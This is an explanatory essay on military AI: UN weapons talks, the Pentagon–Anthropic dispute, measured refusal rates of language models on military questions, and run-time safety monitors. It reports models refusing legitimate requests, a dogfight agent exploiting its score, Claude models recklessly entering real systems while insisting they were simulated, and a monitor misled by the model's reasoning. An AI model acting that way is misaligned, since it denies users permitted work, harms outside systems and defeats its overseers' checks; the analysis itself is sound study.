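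Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all of the proposal's main terms in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. On Friday the talks ran past their deadline. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that some countries, including Russia, were stalling and that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

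At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

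Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The account gives more specific evidence about Russia, which refused to accept the word "negotiate" to the end. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Three days after the conference ended, ICRC president Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control", *ICRC president* (2026).

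Supporters could now negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The rules on human control of American weapons would still come from the existing law of war, Congress and a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

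## May a supplier or an AI model refuse a military use?

An American company may decline to provide AI for a military use, but the government can make refusal expensive. In September 2026 a federal appeals court let the Department of Defense exclude Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, as a supply chain risk. The company had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. AI models can also refuse, because their makers train them to decline some requests. A refusal that the maker intended as a safeguard is a failure to a commander who needs an answer.

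Companies sell much the same language model to everyone, so an identically worded question about how a roadside bomb works may come from a soldier who has to disarm one or from someone who wants to build one. The tracker in an attack drone doesn't raise this problem.

### How often models refuse

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest measured refusal rates. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI, choosing ones that troops commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones. The table shows results for some of the public models. A deflection is a vague reply or a change of subject.

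| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

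The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for the military and so benefits if armies find ordinary models unusable. But they also reported a poor result for the company's own model, which refused 96.7 percent of the questions. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) had presented this model as a match for GPT-5 on military tasks. The company had built it on an OpenAI model that refused 97 percent, so the military training had barely changed the refusal rate.

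The scoring also has gaps. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another AI model judged only the replies that contained one, so a vague reply without such a phrase counted as an answer. The veterans' questions are not public, so outsiders can't easily check that each one was legitimate.

Another test, *ARMOR 2025* (2026), found far fewer refusals. The highest rate among its 20 models was 1.7 percent, or nine questions. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, since FitzGerald and colleagues deliberately picked ones that models tend to refuse. Neither test measured how often models would refuse everyday military requests.

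Even if a model refuses only 1 percent of requests, a staff officer who makes 50 while planning an operation has about a 40 percent chance of at least one refusal. According to *ARMOR 2025*, refusals also tend to concentrate in high-stakes questions, such as when troops may engage a target or how they should treat detainees. But wrong answers were probably more common than refusals. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1 percent of the questions, and its average accuracy was 93.1 percent. An officer knows to ask a lawyer after a refusal but may act on a confident wrong answer about when to open fire.

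The veterans' test contains only legitimate questions, so it has the same flaw as a drone contract that specifies only a detection rate. A model that helped with everything, including a plan to massacre prisoners, would get a perfect score. A balanced test would add unlawful requests and count how many the model helped with. FitzGerald and colleagues want to remove only the safeguards that keep troops from carrying out a mission, but their score doesn't measure whether the other safeguards remain.

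### What else changed when refusals fell

The researchers altered EdgeRunner 20B to make it refuse less, and its other abilities declined. The table shows four of the versions they tested.

| Version | Veterans' questions answered | Average change on military tasks | Average change on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | None | None |
| Moderately altered | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
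| Heavily altered | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Most heavily altered | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

The heavily altered version's scores fell by 24 percent on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft but by only 4 percent on cyber questions. Even the moderately altered version did 13 percent worse on a test of common misconceptions. The researchers read the failed answers and found that the model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often.

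A commander who insists on an answer to every request may therefore get fewer useful answers overall. Suppose a unit makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them as sensitive as the veterans' questions, and the original model is right 80 percent of the time when it answers. That model would give about 761 correct answers. If accuracy falls in line with the military scores, the moderately altered version would give about 772 and the heavily altered version about 683.

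FitzGerald and colleagues call the larger losses unacceptable and recommend training military models without the data that produces such refusals. Their company would like to sell models of this kind, and they have not yet shown that such models avoid the losses.

### Where a limit can sit

Either the model or the company can refuse a military use, and the two kinds of refusal affect troops differently. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three protections on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

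The version for national security customers, Claude Gov, works differently. Its monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The usage policy is only a contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't directly see what the military does with the model.

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude, which was trained for the public, refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, even though the agency was a legitimate user. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem by adapting the model to the agency.

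### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute was about Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

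In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

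Hegseth's January 9 memo on AI then required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

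Amodei refused on February 26. In his statement, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but described some uses as "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

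Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during operations and had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. The company may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer could reasonably object to phoning a supplier for permission during a battle.

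Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record connect this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

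### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, and the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

The law before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The evidence showed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government's views, but added that the department remains free to choose another vendor.

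The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington considered a broader law from 2018 and ruled two to one for the department on September 25. The majority read that law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

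Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Lin's findings suggest that a sudden shutdown by Anthropic is unlikely. Troops could still be in danger, because a model that passed its tests may refuse in a situation nobody tested, and the military depends on the company for the next version. But both risks apply to any supplier that trains its models to refuse, including those that signed the department's terms.

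On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it. As December approached, one designation had been struck down and the other was still in force. The department had already planned to move its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

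### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. A news outlet later published an internal message in which Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei leads a competitor, so his message is weak evidence about how well the safeguard works.

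Because Hegseth's memo applies to every contract for AI services, companies that signed later presumably accepted "any lawful use". A company that gives up its contractual limits in this way can still deliver a model trained to decline some requests, because the term doesn't by itself prohibit that. Employees of two of these companies, OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

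### The White House rule for suppliers

The White House's June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 set a general policy to address the department's fear of a shutdown. It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.

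The grammar leaves it unclear whether government approval would also permit a company to disable a system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests it would, because its summary forbids disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* concludes that a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own.

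This rule is about control after delivery. Lin found that Anthropic can't access a deployed model, so Claude Gov might well satisfy the rule. It is less clear whether a refusal trained into the model before delivery counts as degrading it. It probably doesn't if the company disclosed the refusal and the government accepted the model anyway.

The memorandum also bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the ban doesn't resolve Anthropic's objection. The company was worried about surveillance that is lawful because legislators never anticipated it.

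### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court. Joel Thayer of the institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks it can't reasonably become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

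If a supplier withdraws a tool that troops rely on, the troops may also be less safe than if they had never had it, because they will have stopped practicing the alternative. A clear limit that both sides agree on in advance is much less dangerous, since officers can plan around it. The government's concern therefore applies more strongly to real-time exceptions and surprise refusals than to a written list of two prohibited uses.

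On the other side, a lawful use can still be more than the model can do reliably. American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, but that doesn't show that a language model can tell a bus from a truck. The developer has seen how the model fails in training and knows things a buyer may not. The department could reply that it has its own testers, and that Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests and usually senior review. That reply is less convincing because the department has cut its independent testing office.

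Law also changes more slowly than technology. When analysts had to read every file themselves, the labor required limited how many people a government could watch. A model that reads millions of files removes that limit without a change in the law. Critics of Anthropic can fairly argue that Congress, not a company, should close such gaps, but until Congress acts, someone has to decide whether to provide the tool.

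Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, have partly different reasons behind them. It opposes autonomous warfare mainly because it considers current models too unreliable, a concern that better models and tests could settle. Its objection to mass surveillance is also about rights, so a more capable model could strengthen it.

### Should AI refuse unlawful orders?

Soldiers must obey lawful orders but must refuse clearly unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys in a doubtful case takes a personal risk. The duty to refuse is narrow, but it is a check on a commander who wants to commit a massacre and needs many people to go along with it. Replacing those people with software that always obeys would remove that check.

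Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for someone, should have a similar duty. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes their proposal that designers should make agents reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. The argument draws on the law governing human agents, such as employees and brokers, which assumes that agents must obey the law themselves. This keeps their employers from profiting by having someone else break the law.

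One objection is that the law was written for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to AI, and that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. A further problem in war is that the lawfulness of a strike may depend on who is in the building, and the model has only the information its users and sensors provide. A dishonest user could mislead it, and an enemy could exploit its refusals just as they could exploit a drone's restraints.

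False alarms matter too, because most military requests are lawful. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are unlawful. Under a broad rule, the model refuses anything that looks possibly unlawful, which includes 90 percent of the unlawful requests and 1 percent of the lawful ones. Under a narrow rule that covers only clear cases, it refuses 60 percent of the unlawful requests and 0.01 percent of the lawful ones.

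| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful requests refused | 90 | 60 |
| Lawful requests refused | 999 | 10 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 8% | 86% |

The broad rule stops 30 more unlawful requests than the narrow rule, but it also blocks 989 more lawful ones. It is better only if helping with an unlawful request is more than about 33 times as bad as refusing a lawful one. That could easily be true of a request to plan a massacre, but not of one that breaks a minor regulation. The soldier's duty resembles the narrow rule, which a commander could accept more easily because nearly all its refusals would be justified.

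Soldiers also differ from models in ways that affect how far to trust a refusal. Soldiers can see the prisoners in front of them, and a court can punish them for obeying or disobeying an order. Copies of a model, like drones with identical software, can all make the same mistake.

In principle, a model that refused only unlawful requests would be compatible with "any lawful use". The argument would then be about who decides what is lawful when the model refuses a request that the commander considers lawful. But such a model would not have enforced either of Anthropic's limits, because the company wanted to rule out uses that the law may allow.

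## Can limits on harm be built into a system that pursues a mission?

Engineers can build a limit on harm into a weapon if a machine can check that limit, as with a time limit or a boundary on a map. They do this by putting a simple, separate monitor between the mission software and the controls. This method works much less well for protecting civilians directly, because no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian.

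### What a score leaves out

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), held the final of a simulated air combat contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that an AI agent from Heron Systems, a Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4 and then beat an expert F-16 pilot 5 to 0. The agent won largely through accurate head-on gun attacks.

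The agent flew straight at its opponent while firing and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In training, American pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. These limits prevent accidents and can also protect pilots in combat, who may fly into the debris if they blow up an enemy at very close range.

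The agent was doing what the contest rewarded. To win, it had to keep its opponent inside a one-degree cone in front of its gun (Aviation Today, 2020), and a kill counted however close the two aircraft had come. The agent also had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real pilot has, and a simulated collision could not hurt anyone.

The organizers could have subtracted points for near misses, but an agent that maximizes its score would still attack head-on whenever the expected gain exceeded the penalty. Suppose a win is worth 10 points and head-on attacks raise the chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. The attacks then add 3 points on average, so a smaller penalty would not deter the agent. DeMay and colleagues also warn that extra rewards for good behavior often encourage behavior that nobody intended. A fixed limit, like a cap on wrong engagements, rules out the attack no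 matter how many points it would gain.

### From the simulator to a real fighter

DARPA later put AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, and acknowledged that the first flights differed in some ways from the simulations (DARPA, 2023). The aircraft had several protections. A safety pilot on board could take over. Engineers wrote safety rules into the AI's software and sometimes revised the flight control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The aircraft also had "safety trips" that protected it from dangerous commands. A safety pilot told The Air Current that these let "completely unproven robots" fly at no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

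The trips also saved time. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could change an AI agent and fly it again within hours because the protection did not depend on the agent.

After 21 test missions, the AI flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's statement that the AI broke none of the training rules. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots never had to switch it off during the dogfights. But when Air & Space Forces Magazine and other outlets asked who had won, the program manager cited classification. Outsiders therefore know that the AI followed the rules, but not how many fights it may have lost by doing so.

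### When an AI misjudges its surroundings

An AI system may also cause harm because it wrongly concludes that its actions have no real effects. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Nobody had told them which systems were off limits.

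Anthropic identified two faults. The models were reckless, pursuing their task even when this could cause harm, and their reasoning was biased, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. In the most serious case, the model kept asserting that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran parts of that test with stronger evidence, the model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, a model stopped once it realized that the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns.

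Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done. In a simulation of the most serious incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the model involved in the actual incident. Those figures may not predict behavior outside a simulation. Anthropic was also judging its own products, although it has given METR, an outside evaluator, wide access for an independent investigation.

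In the assessment, one of Anthropic's monitors was an AI model that read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions. It flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. In another incident, however, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it. A monitor can use what a system reports about itself, but it also needs evidence that the system can't influence.

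Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. That barrier would have worked regardless of what the models believed.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to moving machines. A separate monitor overrides a complex controller when it is about to break a set limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the parts, which work in this order:

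1. The *primary controller*, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, issues a command. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. The *monitor* predicts where the command would take the vehicle, and checks whether a backup could still keep the vehicle within the limit from there.
3. If it could, a switch lets the command through unchanged.
4. If not, the switch gives control to the *backup controller*, which performs a simple maneuver that engineers have verified, such as a climb.
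5. The primary controller gets control back when the vehicle is safe or meets some other set condition.

The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle can be within its limit and already be unable to avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time.

A vehicle moving at speed *v* that brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. A drone flying at 30 meters per second that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 90 meters. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone travels another 15 meters, so the switch to the backup must begin at least 105 meters from the boundary. If jamming makes the drone's position uncertain by 100 meters, that distance becomes 205 meters. A drone crossing an area 400 meters wide at that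 speed would then have no room to operate, because the margins on the two sides total 410 meters.

The main advantage of this design is that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they retrain the AI. Retraining may make the results of thousands of test flights obsolete, but the evidence that the drone will stay inside its boundary remains good. That evidence covers only the boundary, so a drone with a very poor tracker would stay in its area but hit nothing, or hit the wrong vehicles there.

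A sudden switch can be disruptive, so some designs blend the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this formula:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ = e^(−β*h*), where *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it began its backup maneuver now, and β sets how quickly the backup gains influence as that margin shrinks. When the margin is zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If the designers choose β so that λ is 0.5 at a margin of 100 meters, it is 0.25 at 200 meters and about 0.03 at 500.

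The researchers tested this on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force (the load on the aircraft and pilot during a maneuver). The aircraft stayed within the altitude and area limits but exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the researchers had modeled. The system also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. The lead researcher runs a company that develops such technology, but the paper reports these shortcomings. The flights did not show how the system would handle an AI pilot, which might find commands that no human would try.

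### The F-16 system that prevents crashes

The best evidence that run-time assurance works comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service in 2014. The human pilot is the primary controller. The monitor uses the aircraft's position and a digital terrain map to predict the path of an emergency recovery. When that path would come too close to the ground, the backup rolls the wings level, pulls up at five g, and then returns control to the pilot.

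In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system pulled the jet out of the dive.

Its designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists in order:

1. *Do no harm*: the system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger.
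2. *Do not interfere*: pilots must still be able to fly low, use weapons, maneuver in combat and fly in close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions*: the system must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

It can make sense to put preventing collisions last in a collision-avoidance system, because the system protects nobody if pilots turn it off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot indicated that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do that.

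The designers therefore needed to know when an activation would annoy a pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. From these results, the researchers decided that an activation doesn't count as a nuisance if the system takes over with less than 1.5 seconds left before a recovery would scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

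Other features reduce false activations. The system stays off during landing and aerial refueling, and when a component it depends on has failed. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

Development testing included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. If those recoveries were independent and realistic, testers could be 90 percent confident that the failure rate was below about one in 725. Recoveries on the same flight are not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

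Auto GCAS has a strong record in service. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The manufacturer has an interest in a high count, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar one, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service. Officials also checked whether pilots would have survived without it. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science, for *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, that the pilots in two cases from 2020 woke during the recovery but would have acted too late.

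### An ethical governor for weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons in 2007. Arkin called it an *ethical governor*, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. The governor allows an attack only if the commander's orders call for it and no prohibition drawn from the law of war or the rules of engagement applies. It then looks for a weapon and an aim point that would keep damage to the surroundings acceptable. If it finds none, the weapon does not fire.

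Arkin's group tested a version in simulation. In one scenario, an aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery is a protected site. This check is much like the one in the F-16 because both compare a position with a map.

The comparison fails when the governor has to identify people. The F-16's monitor can calculate the distance to the ground from instruments and a map. A governor that forbids attacks on civilians must first distinguish them from combatants, who may disguise themselves. If it relies for this on the same software that proposed the attack, it adds no protection against that software's mistakes in identifying civilians.

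The earlier example had 100 hostile vehicles and 1,000 others, with the drones at the aggressive setting, A. Suppose that 20 of the hostile vehicles and 400 of the others are inside a no-strike zone, and that a second sensor, which makes different mistakes from the first, could catch 30 of the 50 wrong engagements but would also block five hits.

| Governor | Hits | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|
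| None | 95 | 50 |
| "Never attack a harmless vehicle", using the drones' own software | 95 | 50 |
| No-strike zone | 76 | 30 |
| Second sensor | 90 | 20 |

The rule that sounds most ethical has no effect, because the software has already labeled all 50 vehicles as hostile. The no-strike zone prevents 20 wrong engagements without having to recognize any vehicles, but it also loses 19 hits. The second sensor prevents more wrong engagements and loses fewer hits than the zone, provided its errors are different.

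A weapon also needs a safe action to fall back on. An attack drone could break off its attack and come down in an empty field. But a naval gun shooting down incoming missiles has no equivalent of the F-16's climb, because holding fire may get the ship's crew killed.

Switching off the F-16's Auto GCAS mainly endangers the pilot, whereas switching off a weapon's governor endangers people near the target, who have no say in the decision. A governor for weapons therefore needs stricter rules about who can override it, and a record of when they do. Auto GCAS does not intervene when its own data may be wrong, but a governor with faulty data should block the attack.

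### Limits a machine can check

Some limits require only a measurement, while others require a judgment that engineers can't reduce to one.

| Limit | What the monitor would compare | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock with a deadline | Civilians arrive before the deadline |
| Area | The weapon's position with a boundary | The enemy jams or falsifies the position signal |
| No-strike list | The target's coordinates with a list of protected sites | The list is wrong or out of date |
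| Type of target | A sensor image with learned patterns | The monitor makes the same mistake as the tracker |
| No attacks on civilians or people who surrender | Nothing it can measure reliably | The answer depends on behavior and context |
| Proportionality | Estimated harm with a maximum set by the commander | The estimate is wrong, or the target isn't worth that much harm |

Monitors could therefore enforce much of what Directive 3000.09 and the Red Cross propose about time and area, but not the Red Cross's condition that no civilians be present. A commander has to establish by other means that there are none, and can then set a boundary and a deadline tight enough for that to remain true. The monitor can keep the weapon within those limits, but it cannot check the commander's judgment about civilians.

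To apply the proportionality rule, a commander could set a maximum of, say, two expected civilian deaths for a particular target, and a monitor can check an estimate against that limit. But if the target turns out to be an empty truck instead of a rocket launcher, two deaths may no longer be acceptable, and the monitor would still allow the attack.

### Measuring judgment

DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) addresses the part that monitors can't check. It is meant to produce benchmarks, not weapons or governors. In 2024 the agency gave contracts to seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New Mexico, to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it.

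A commander could use such benchmarks to learn where a system performs well and where it doesn't. A drone might do well against a lone tank in a desert but badly when armed men are in a crowd, and the commander could then restrict it to deserts. But a benchmark needs correct answers. If six of ten experienced military lawyers would approve a strike and four would not, scoring the system on whether it agrees with the majority reveals little about whether its judgment is sound. Test designers can still use the case to check whether the system recognizes that the decision is difficult and refers it to a person.

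## Do more accurate systems harm fewer civilians?

More accurate systems usually harm fewer civilians per strike, but total harm can grow if an army strikes more often or in more crowded places. Outsiders can't tell which effect has been larger, because governments rarely disclose which strikes relied on AI.

### The argument from precision

Supporters of better targeting systems argue that these systems help both commanders and bystanders, since a better camera can make an army less likely to miss a target or attack the wrong one. Accuracy also lets an army use less explosive. Bomber crews in the Second World War often dropped hundreds of bombs on a district to destroy one factory, whereas a single guided bomb has a good chance of hitting it.

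Civilian casualties can also hurt the mission for weeks. Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, estimated that a typical incident in Afghanistan, in which international forces killed or injured two civilians, led to about six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

Larry Lewis of CNA, a nonprofit that does research for the US military, has spent years studying how such incidents happen. Sometimes troops hit their intended target without realizing that civilians were nearby. In other cases they mistake civilians for fighters. Software that predicts the size of a blast helps only with the first problem, and Lewis found that misidentification was a major cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

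In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski propose using AI against both problems. It could warn that people have entered the area since the last check, that a site has changed since analysts assessed it, or that operators have started following the wrong vehicle. It could also recognize a symbol such as a red cross. Even a commander who didn't care about civilians would want most of these warnings, because they also prevent wasted attacks.

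However, Lewis also found that, in data from Afghanistan for 2010 and 2011, drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft, even though drones can watch a target for hours. Lewis and a coauthor pointed to differences in training as a possible reason. Training matters because even with good sensors, operators must know what to look for to protect civilians.

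### Fewer errors, more strikes

In a hypothetical example, a new system halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, and finds targets so quickly that the army strikes five times as often.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 500 |
| Share that hit the wrong target | 10% | 5% |
| Strikes on the right target | 90 | 475 |
| Strikes on the wrong target | 10 | 25 |

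The new system has half the error rate, but the army makes 15 more mistakes because it carries out more strikes. At an error rate of 5 percent, the army could carry out only 200 strikes without exceeding the old total of 10 mistakes. For 500 strikes, the error rate would have to be 2 percent or lower.

Strikes on the right target can kill bystanders too. If each of these strikes kills 0.2 civilians on average and each wrong strike kills two, the old system kills 38 civilians and the new one kills 145. Even a system that never misidentified a target would kill 100 civilians over 500 strikes.

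A supporter of the new system can fairly reply that the army is also destroying far more of its intended targets. The old system would need about 528 strikes to hit 475 targets, and 53 of those strikes would be mistakes. If the army has to destroy all 475 targets to win, the new system cuts the number of mistakes by more than half and may end the war sooner. But if the army would have settled for the 90 most important targets, it didn't need the extra strikes and chose to make them, a choice the software made easier.

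Armies may use faster software and more precise weapons to carry out more strikes. Analysts who need a day to find each target look for the most important ones. If software finds hundreds in an hour, commanders can also strike less important targets, for which the intelligence may be thinner. Confidence in a precise weapon may also lead them to approve a strike in a town that they would once have ruled out.

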